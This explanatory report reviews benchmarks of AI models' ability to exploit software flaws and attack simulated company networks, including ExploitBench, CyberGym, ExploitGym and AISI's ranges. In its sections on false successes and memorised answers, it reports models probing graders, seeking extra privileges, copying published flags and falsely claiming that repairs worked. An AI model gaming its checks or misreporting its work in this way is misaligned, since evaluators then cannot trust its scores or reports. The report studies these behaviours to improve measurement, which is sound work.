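Lee and Brumley also warn against treating ExploitBench scores as the success rate of real attacks. An attacker needs a payload that does something useful, must avoid security software, and may want to keep access afterwards. ExploitBench requires only a harmless proof that the code ran. It also fixes the exact version of the engine, whereas an attacker may not know which version the target has or what state its memory is in. The three repeated checks measure reliability on one known version, not across different machines.

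The engine is also only one part of a browser. Cheng and colleagues compare running code in V8 to taking over a single browser tab. An attacker would normally need to get past further protections to take over the whole computer.

### A crash or a working exploit

Many tests stop much earlier. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The model receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. The median description is 24 words long, while the median project has almost 390,000 lines of code, so much of the work is finding the faulty code and a path to it.

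The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11.9% of the flaws. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for verified defenders, 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. If a crash counts as success, current models can succeed on most flaws from a description, and the strongest models score about the same. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly pointed out that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum on many older benchmarks that the results hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits.

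*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) begins where CyberGym ends. The model receives the code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, and must use these to build an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The environment contains a secret that the model can reach only by running such code. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs (520), V8 (185) and the core of the Linux operating system (193).

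In the main test, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. The testers turned off the companies' safety filters for this test. With OpenAI's normal filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 solved no tasks.

The team then switched the protections on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120, and GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54. The remaining models solved none.

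Later scores are higher. Neowin gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 42.4% for the model in its title. But Neowin also gives about 26% for GPT-5.5, twice its share in the original study. The later tests probably used more generous settings, such as a longer time limit, which may explain part of the increase.

The table sorts GPT-5.5's results by score. In the ExploitGym rows, the percentages are shares of all 898 tasks.

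| What counts as success | Test | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the faulty code | ExploitBench | 100% |
| Crashing the unpatched program | CyberGym | 82% |
| Triggering the flaw in V8 | ExploitBench | 66% |
| Running unauthorised code through any flaw, protections off | ExploitGym | 23% |
| Running unauthorised code through the assigned flaw, protections off | ExploitGym | 13% |
| The same, with protections on | ExploitGym | 2% |
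| Running code of the attacker's choice in V8, protections on | ExploitBench | 0% |

The seven figures are consistent with each other because they measure different stages of the work on different sets of flaws. But someone could cite the first two rows to argue that GPT-5.5 could use nearly any published flaw, or the last two to argue that it could use hardly any.

The set of flaws can matter as much as the definition. With V8's protections on, Mythos Preview ran code on 18 of 41 flaws in ExploitBench (44%) but on only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym (9%). This is partly because ExploitBench gives the model the patch and three runs, while ExploitGym by default withholds the patch and allows one run. ExploitGym also includes many errors that automatic testing tools found, some of which may be impossible to exploit. Nobody has written a working exploit for every task, so the highest possible score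 is unknown. If the 42.4% figure covers the full set, at least 380 of the tasks have a solution.

Comparing crashes and exploits for the same flaws avoids this problem. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues made this comparison at Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), using 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the flaws and a working exploit for eight. Opus 4.8, a public Anthropic model, produced 11 crashes and two exploits.

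The result was similar for 21 flaws in the core of Windows, where the models had no source code to read. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws and gained full control of it through eight, while Opus 4.8 crashed it through 15 and never gained full control. Counting only crashes would make the two models look fairly close, even though Mythos Preview was far ahead in exploits.

The costs differ too. Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200, and its eight takeovers cost $15,700, or almost $2,000 each. Fang and colleagues had put the cost of one of GPT-4's exploits at $8.80. The Windows exploits were much harder, which is another reason not to treat every "exploited flaw" as the same achievement.

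Whether a model can turn a crash into an exploit depends partly on the flaw. Some flaws may allow only a crash, and failing to go further on those is not evidence of a weaker model. But both of Anthropic's models faced the same flaws, so the difference between eight takeovers and none must come from the models or from chance.

### Unintended routes and false successes

In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 tasks but received credit for only 120. In the other 90, it used a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview did this in 69 tasks. Often the model found a more useful flaw nearby while examining the assigned one. Less often, it dismissed the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another.

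These cases should count if the question is whether a model can break into the program, which is what an attacker would care about, but not if the question is whether it can exploit the assigned flaw. Wang, Schiller and colleagues leave them out of the main score but treat them as an important sign of ability. Because the software is old, a model may already have known about the program's other flaws.

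The team sorted the successes with two AI judges, one based on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6. On 58 cases labelled by human experts, the GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts every time and the Claude judge 56 times. Both of the Claude judge's mistakes gave credit for an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge assessed the Mythos Preview runs, so Mythos Preview's 157 may be slightly too high.

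The choice matters even more when the model has to find the flaw itself. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave models the code of a program with a known flaw but no description of the flaw. The model had to find a flaw, trigger a crash, and write a repair that stopped the crash without breaking the program. GPT-5.4 did all this in 66% of 920 tasks. In only 22% of the tasks, its repair also fixed the flaw the testers had in mind. The 66% figure better measures whether the model can find and fix some flaw, while the 22% figure better measures whether it can find a particular one.

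Spending limits also changed the result. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 38% of the tasks with a limit of $10 each and 63% without one, so many of its failures under the limit were due to budget rather than inability.

Other apparent successes involve no real attack. In early versions of ExploitBench, a submission could read the grader's secrets from the disk or imitate a crash, until Lee and Brumley fixed both problems. In the final version, they found 19 cases of a model trying to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges on the test machine, and two of a model trying to write files where it wasn't allowed. None of these attempts earned credit. Another 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses and also failed, though many of these may have been careless rather than attempts to cheat.

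Models can also misreport their own results. Shi and colleagues read 200 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5 and found cases where it claimed that a repair had worked without checking it, or emphasized the steps that had worked and played down those that had failed.

AISI reported in July 2026 that models attempt prohibited shortcuts during tests. A high score is therefore only as trustworthy as the method used to verify success, and a model's own claim of success is not enough. Shortcuts can also make a score too low, because a model that uses turns trying to get around the grader has fewer left for the task.

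## Old flaws and new ones: tests for memorised answers

Most execution tests use a stale environment, a target frozen at an old software version whose flaws and fixes have since become public. Testers like such targets because a known flaw with a known fix is easy to grade. But the score can be too high if the model learned the solution in training or found it online during the test. A sound attempt can also fail because the old software no longer runs as it once did, which makes the score too low.

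Both problems can occur in a single run. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe two attempts at old capture-the-flag tasks in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* in which the agent couldn't reach the target. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, wrote that the challenge was "well-known", and produced the correct flag. Claude Opus 4.8 found the organisers' published solution on GitHub, with the flag in it. Both runs counted as solved. An equally skilled model with no memory of the task and no web access would have scored zero, because it would have had no target to attack.

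Broken targets are common in old collections. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) wanted to reuse 210 tasks from student competitions held between 2017 and 2023, but 26 had missing files, inconsistent setups or similar faults, and they could not recover all of them. Rebuilding software can also break it, because the build may download newer versions of the libraries it depends on, which may change how the flaw behaves. Lee and Brumley prevent this in ExploitBench by using the version of every library that was available on a set date.

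### From 100% to 39%

OpenAI published the best-known comparison of old and new flaws in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are all public, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Citing "contamination concerns", OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this test and Sol scored 5.5%.

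OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the footnotes to the company's launch announcement show that the two tests differ in much more than the age of the flaws. The difference in scores therefore doesn't measure how much of the old scores came from memory.

| | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20, across 13 Chrome releases |
| Target | V8 | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
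| What earns credit | Each of 16 abilities, with full credit for running the attacker's code | Running the attacker's code |
| How attempts combine | Everything the model achieved in five attempts | Probably an average over attempts |
| Highest possible score | 100% | Unknown, because some flaws may not allow code to run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Because ExploitBench gives partial credit, a model could score 56% without once running its own code, by showing on every flaw the nine of 16 abilities that don't require getting out of V8's sandbox. The same model would score 0% on the newer set. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, but it ran its own code on only about 51–75% of the flaws if it showed between two abilities (just enough to reach the faulty code) and nine on the rest. Astra scored 100%, which is possible only if it ran its own code on all 41 flaws.

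The number of attempts also affects the score. With 20 flaws, a count of those exploited at least once would move in steps of five percentage points, so 5.5% and 39.0% look like averages over repeated attempts (11 and 78 successes in 200 runs would fit). If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw in every attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 92% of the time. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the rest, five attempts would still give 39%. Under ExploitBench's rule of crediting the best of five attempts, Astra's 39.0% would therefore become a score between 39% and 92%. At the top of that range, most of the fall from 100% would come from the difference in how attempts are counted.

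According to a footnote in the launch announcement, Sol scored only 5.5% because the test limited it to 300 turns. At similar settings with fewer limits it reached 11.5%, which is the second figure sometimes given for Sol. Under the best-of-five rule, 11.5% would become between 11.5% and 46%, and the top of that range is not far below the 51–75% estimated for the old set. The 11.5% is also a fairer measure of what a customer could get out of Sol, since customers don't face the limit. Using it reduces Astra's score on new flaws from about seven times Sol's to about three and a half times, unless Astra would also have gained from looser limits.

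OpenAI also did not match the two sets for difficulty. The newer set includes official Chrome releases, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit. An old engine also has more flaws to exploit. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been assigned, which dated from 2023. It then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that one to run its code. The frozen engine still contained the 2024 flaw, which would have been fixed in a current release. OpenAI rightly gives this as an example of contamination, but any attacker has the same advantage against out-of-date software.

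The two sets differed in difficulty and scoring, so memorisation can't account for all of Astra's 61-point drop. It may account for very little of it, and the published figures don't allow a narrower estimate.

Memory can't account for all of Astra's ability. The 39.0% comes from flaws that were not public when its training data ended. During the same test, Astra also found two flaws that the maintainers didn't know about, and used them in its exploits. Nobody had published a solution to either, so Astra couldn't have remembered one. But two finds don't give a success rate, and they don't show how many of the 41 older exploits drew on something Astra had read.

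### Flaws newer than the training data

A cleaner way to use new flaws is to split one test by the date the flaws became public and grade both parts the same way. Wang and colleagues did this for four 2025 models in the original CyberGym study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the flaws made public before its training data ended and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, reproduced 7.7% and 8.0%, and o4-mini 2.4% and 2.8%. Only GPT-4.1 did worse on later flaws, reproducing 5.6% against 9.7% of earlier ones. That drop could be chance, since the 5.6% is eight successes on 142 flaws.

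This is decent evidence that memorised answers mattered little for those models on that test. But even a drop of nearly 50% was not statistically significant, so the later halves were too small to rule out a moderate effect. The models also failed most of the time. Current models were trained on more text and can do more with memorised material, so the result may not apply to them.

Lee, Bae and Yun tested agents on new challenges by entering them in five competitions that were still running. The agents, built on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the old ones, but the live competitions may have been harder. In a second experiment, the team kept the old challenges and changed only the instructions, telling the agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the task. For two of the models, solutions fell from 49 to 35 in 360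 attempts. They attribute this mostly to contamination, but the drop is hard to interpret because an agent following the instruction literally might also have avoided using ordinary security knowledge.

New flaws don't protect against answers that a model finds during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their agents web search, its score on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied the flag from a public source in 63 of them and followed a published solution in the other eight. One agent installed the benchmark's software package and printed the answer. Cutting off the internet prevents most of this, but it removes a tool that human competitors routinely use.

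The protection is also temporary. The flaws from June to August 2026 were new to Astra, but they may well be in the training data of its successors. A test built on recent flaws needs constant replacement, which makes it harder to compare one year's models with the next.

### Patched builds and changing values

Comparing an attempt's effect on the vulnerable and patched versions of a program removes many false successes, but it is less precise than it looks.

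Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined every CyberGym task and one complete set of attempts by the model GLM-5.3. The model passed 1,286 of 1,507 tasks. Ding and Wu judged that its input had triggered a flaw other than the intended one in 89 of those, and they found insufficient evidence to decide in ten more. Excluding both groups lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. In one task targeting HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text, the model's input triggered an unrelated error in the library and passed because the "fixed" copy happened to repair that error too.

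The comparison can also reject correct attempts. Ding and Wu judged that in 217 tasks the supposedly fixed copy still contained all or part of the intended flaw. An input that triggers the intended flaw may then crash both copies and receive no credit. These counts are estimates, because much of the audit relied on AI reviewers, and Ding and Wu say the verdicts on individual attempts need independent checking.

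OpenAI ran into a related problem with SEC-bench Pro, a test built on 183 flaws in browser engines. The test's public grader compares the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the program. OpenAI found that this still didn't reliably identify the flaw behind a crash, so it added an AI agent that reads the transcript and checks whether fixing the intended files stops the attempt from working.

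None of these comparisons shows whether a model remembered an input from a public bug report or worked it out itself. Either kind of input will crash the old copy but not the new one.

Changing the values in a test between runs catches some recall. If the program generates a new flag each time, a flag copied from a website will not be accepted. That would have invalidated the 63 copied flags in Lee and colleagues' logs and both successes against unreachable targets, but it would not have stopped an agent from following a published solution step by step against a working target. ExploitBench also changes memory layouts and secret numbers, yet Astra's recalled flaw from 2024 still earned full credit because Astra had remembered a way in rather than a value.

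### Altered code and new flaws

Testers can also change the program so that the published answer no longer works. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *PATCHBENCH* for the defensive task of repairing flaws. They first estimated how often models reproduce the developers' own repair. To do so, they collected the models' repairs for 300 public flaws and scored each for similarity to the developers' version, comparing the changed lines and the structure of the surrounding code. They classed a repair as memorised if its score was above a fixed threshold.

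| Model | Repairs classed as memorised, model alone | Repairs classed as memorised, model with agent software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

The averages are 11% and 25%. Shen and colleagues suggest that agent software shows the model more of the surrounding code, which helps it recall the original repair. A less worrying explanation is that the agent works out the same repair independently. Security repairs are often tiny (in CyberGym the median one changes seven lines), and when the fault is a missing check there may be only one sensible place to put it. An agent that can run the program and study the crash is more likely to find that place without relying on memory. Because similarity doesn't show how the model arrived at its repair, the figures are better read as an upper estimate of copying than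 as a measurement of it.

To make copying useless, the team built 213 new tasks. Where it was still possible, they put an old flaw back into the newest version of the program by reversing its repair. They then renamed variables, rearranged loops and conditions, and wrote a new reference repair by hand. They also chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, so an agent couldn't succeed just by following the crash report.

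On these altered tasks, the three best agents still stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through OpenAI's Codex software, had managed 97.3% on the unaltered flaws. The tasks and some of the agents differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the high pass rate on old flaws didn't depend on remembering the repairs. The ease of the test mattered more. The three agents' pass rates fell to 75–82% when Shen and colleagues tried other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and to about half when the program also had to keep working normally. Across all 11 agents, checking only the original crash inflated the pass rate by a factor of 1.83. These results all concern repair, and a model may behave differently when attacking code.

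Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that even a newly made task may follow an old pattern. A model that has seen thousands of missing length checks may spot another without doing the analysis that the testers meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of harmless alterations in advance and reporting scores on the original and altered versions side by side. For attacks, that would mean testing the same flaws in familiar and unfamiliar code with the same grading, the control that OpenAI's comparison lacks.

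A stricter test uses flaws that have never been public. *ZeroDayBench* gave agents 22 new critical vulnerabilities to find and repair in open-source programs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet do this on their own. These models are well behind current ones. Their failure also doesn't show that their scores on older tests came from memory, because finding and repairing an unfamiliar flaw is harder than exploiting one that somebody has described.

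Privately written programs offer a similar safeguard. SRE-Bench contains 262 files compiled from 19 unpublished programs, and the model has to work out what each does without the source code. Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt, and Sol solved 55.9%. Neither model could have read about these programs, so memory of the answers can't explain the scores or the difference between them. Understanding compiled code is only one of the skills an attacker needs.

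For a US government competition in automated repair, experts wrote 63 flaws by hand to avoid the problem of memorised answers. Shen and colleagues consider this method too costly to extend to many programs. New flaws also prevent memorisation only while they stay secret, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair.

### What transcripts can show

When a model submits the right answer without having done any work, that suggests it remembered the answer. A failure before a success can be evidence against recall. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold after failed attempts. On a 2023 competition challenge that only 4% of teams had solved, the first version of the agent used its whole budget on a dead end, and a later version found the flag in 18 steps. If the model had remembered the flag, it would probably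 have submitted it on the first attempt.

Milner and colleagues audited transcripts from six strong 2026 models, covering 1,056 correct flags. They traced 72.9% of the flags to an attack that the agent had carried out. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had derived the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Only 17 of these unsupported flags came from contamination, meaning memory or an outside source, while 151 had been exposed somewhere in the task. On Cybench, the unsupported share reached 31%.

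So on these tasks, careless design inflated scores far more than visible cheating did. But Milner and colleagues could establish only that an attack took place, not where the idea came from. If a model remembers a published exploit, types it in and runs it, the transcript shows an executed attack, and the audit counts it as genuine.

*MobileCybench* (2026), a test on phone apps, has the same limitation. Its audit found that no successful agent given only the packaged app had looked up the source code online. But ten of the 124 successful runs left no transcript, and the audit can't rule out that the models had seen the code in training.

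### Answers and techniques

A specialist who attacks a browser knows the usual ways to turn a small memory error into control of the program, because other people worked these out and wrote them down. Lee and Brumley found that models draw on such techniques too. A remembered technique can work on a flaw that nobody has seen before, unlike a remembered answer, which works only on the target it was written for.

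Astra relied partly on memory when it switched from the 2023 flaw to the 2024 one. It recalled a specific public flaw but still had to build an exploit for it. A human expert attacking a browser more than two years out of date would do something similar, looking through the flaws published since that version for one that was easier to use.

Angulo and colleagues argue that prior exposure counts as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score without using the claimed ability. Whether Astra's recall contaminates the result therefore depends on the claim. The 100% is fair evidence that Astra can break into an engine of that age, because recalling a known flaw is a legitimate way to do it. For the claim that Astra can exploit whichever flaw becomes public next month, the 39.0% is much closer to the right number, though it may be too low because some of the 20 flaws may not be exploitable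 at all.

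## Simulated company networks

After taking over one machine in a company, an intruder usually still has to reach the valuable data, which is on other machines and often under other people's accounts. The intruder has to find those machines and gain access to each one along the way. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test this longer kind of attack. AISI builds its own ranges, so a model is less likely to have been trained on the solution than with an old competition puzzle or a catalogued flaw.

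AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring its network to taking full control of it. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

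Ranges became more important as models mastered isolated tasks. AISI has six isolated tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight to 12 hours. In May 2026, it reported that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. The latest version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in only six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, even though the limit there was 100 million tokens.

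The Last Ones is longer than any of the six tasks, but length is probably not the whole explanation. In an isolated task, the model works on one problem that the task's builders have already chosen. In a range, it also has to decide which machine to try next, remember what it found on earlier ones, and notice when something it found hours ago becomes useful.

### The arithmetic of a long attack

If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a single failure ends the attack, an attacker completes all 32 steps about 19% of the time, as calculated earlier. At 99% reliability per step, the figure is 0.99³², or about 72%. In general, if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ, and the attacker completes an average of p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) steps before the first failure.

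| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 31.5 |

The difference between a model with a 95% success rate per step and one with a 99% rate would be hard to see in a test of isolated tasks. In 20 attempts, the first would fail about once and the second would probably not fail at all. But the second would finish a 32-step range nearly four times as often. A small improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap when testers count only completed attacks.

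Real runs don't follow this formula closely. A failed step rarely ends a run, because the model can retry until it runs out of tokens or time. But a retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt.

The steps also differ in difficulty and depend on each other. A model that misreads the network's layout early may spend the rest of the run on the wrong machines.

One hard step can lower a model's completion rate more than all the other steps combined. A model that is 99.9% reliable on 31 steps and 30% reliable on the remaining one completes the attack 29% of the time, about as often as a model that is 96% reliable on every step. To complete the attack reliably, the first model would need to improve on only one step, while the second would need to improve on all of them. The completion rate doesn't show this difference, so AISI also reports how many steps each model completes.

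### Agents that stopped at the first machine

In October 2025, agents seldom got far beyond the first machine. The PACEbench test, whose networks contain both vulnerable and patched machines, also includes chained tasks. In these, the agent can reach some machines only through others it has already taken over. Liu and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each task. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.41 out of 1 on tasks with a single vulnerable machine, 0.26 on networks with several machines and 0.27 on the chained tasks.

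In one chained task, agents took over the outermost server but then failed to gain higher privileges, find the internal targets or move on to the next machine. Several models could exploit a certain flaw when the vulnerable machine was the only one present, but none could when it was one of several, even though the agent could reach all of them directly.

Liu and colleagues also placed known flaws behind three up-to-date web application firewalls, which block suspicious requests to a website. Nobody had published a way around these versions, so the agent had to discover one to succeed, and every model scored zero.

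Some failures had little to do with security knowledge. The DeepSeek and Qwen models often stopped partway through the longer tasks because they exceeded their context limit, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

The scaffold also affected the results. Liu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in CAI, an existing framework for security agents, and in their own scaffold, which divides the attack into reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation and uses a second model to condense the record of earlier actions. Their scaffold's total score was 65% higher than CAI's, and it used 28% more tokens. On the chained tasks, it scored 0.27 and CAI scored about 0.07. The comparison may favor their scaffold because they built it and ran the tests themselves. Still, it shows that results on a long attack can depend heavily on the scaffold as well as the model.

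Liu and colleagues concluded that current models did not yet pose a general threat. The conclusion was reasonable for the models they tested, which included GPT-5-mini but not the full GPT-5, but it soon stopped being true.

### Progress on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models, from GPT-4o (released in August 2024) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026). With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run by any model completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never completed more than three.

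The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but the paper estimates that those steps would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. By that estimate, the completed steps would take an expert an average of 16 minutes each, and the remaining ten would take 48 minutes each. AISI's later reports give 20 hours for the whole range.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported in April 2026 that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16.

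The steps were also not equally hard for the model. If they had been, and failures were independent, a completion rate of 30% would imply about a 96% chance of success at each step. The model would then complete 18 steps on average, and its failed runs would stop after about 12. But the three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 completed steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. The model completed the early steps more reliably than this calculation predicts and failed mostly in the later ones, which fits the longer times that experts would need for those steps.

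Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing parts of the range, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

| Model | Average steps, The Last Ones | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
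|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | Never | Never |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.8 (10 million), 16 (100 million) | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 (100 million) | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, May version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In ten attempts each, two equally good models with a true completion rate of 45% would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved. AISI takes them as a sign that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions with the same name.

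The newer version finished the 32-step attack more often than the seven-step one, so the number of steps doesn't reliably show how hard a network is to attack. Each network's builders decide what counts as a step. The completion rates also come from only two networks, and a model that happens to have learned the right technique for the hardest part of one will score higher than it would on average across many networks.

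### The effect of a larger budget

In the seven-model paper, the number of completed steps rose by a roughly constant amount each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor. This number did not level off before the maximum budget of 100 million tokens. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the number of completed steps by up to 59%.

An operator can get this improvement without special skill by letting the model run for longer. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. A test that stops at 10 million tokens may show roughly what a casual user would achieve in a short session, but it underestimates what anyone could achieve with $100.

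McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined where the improvement stops. They estimated how fast each model's score was still rising between half the maximum token budget and the maximum, and counted it as having levelled off if it was rising at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview.

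McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached a point it couldn't get past however long it ran. Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps, and a run that has finished the attack has no steps left to complete. AISI had earlier reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but that report was about the April version, and McFadyen and colleagues used the newer one.

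A run of this length is far too long for a model to process at once. In the study's standard setup, the model summarizes its earlier work whenever the text passes 130,000 tokens, then continues from the summary. A bad summary could omit a detail needed later in the attack, so a range partly measures how well this summarizing works.

Several short attempts are not always a good substitute for one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks in which the model's earlier actions change the environment. They didn't include The Last Ones in that comparison, but the finding should apply there too, because the model has to take over the first machine again in each new attempt.

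The study also found that newer models tend to make better use of a large budget. A fixed low limit may therefore understate the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, and make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets instead of a single score.

AISI keeps the low limit of 2.5 million tokens on its isolated tasks because, without it, recent models succeed so often that the tasks no longer distinguish between them.

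### Open-weight models fall further behind

Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's monitoring, so AISI also measures how far these models trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open-weight model when AISI ran its comparison. On 70 isolated tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

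DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a similar difference. It matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the isolated tasks. But it did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the strongest models for attacks even when it was new.

One explanation is that open-weight models have improved faster at individual techniques than at sustaining a long operation. GLM-5.2's runs don't settle whether this is right. On average, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. AISI notes that such a stall could mean the model lacked the skill for that step or was losing track of the whole attack. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the isolated tasks because it has so few ranges.

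AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be a little shorter. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, though repeated runs help little if the model gets stuck in the same place every time.

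### Zero Energy

AISI deliberately put weak spots in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and neither network had active defenders. AISI therefore concluded from the first completions only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. The result did not show how it would do against a well-defended network.

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, addressed that question much more directly. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI describes the range as its hardest to date, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no attack route planted for the model to find. The builders tried to make the network secure.

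Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network has three separately managed parts, for general company business, administration and research. All three use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling accounts and permissions.

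Hardening here included single sign-on, a separate workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted traffic inside the network, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that detects and blocks suspicious activity).

The model started on a machine connected to the network, with no internet access and no login details for the company's systems. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network and prove it by retrieving a secret belonging to the main administrator account there. AISI gave it no further guidance.

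AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs in which the model reached the objective | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with these figures, but the medians are a better guide to what an operator should expect. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

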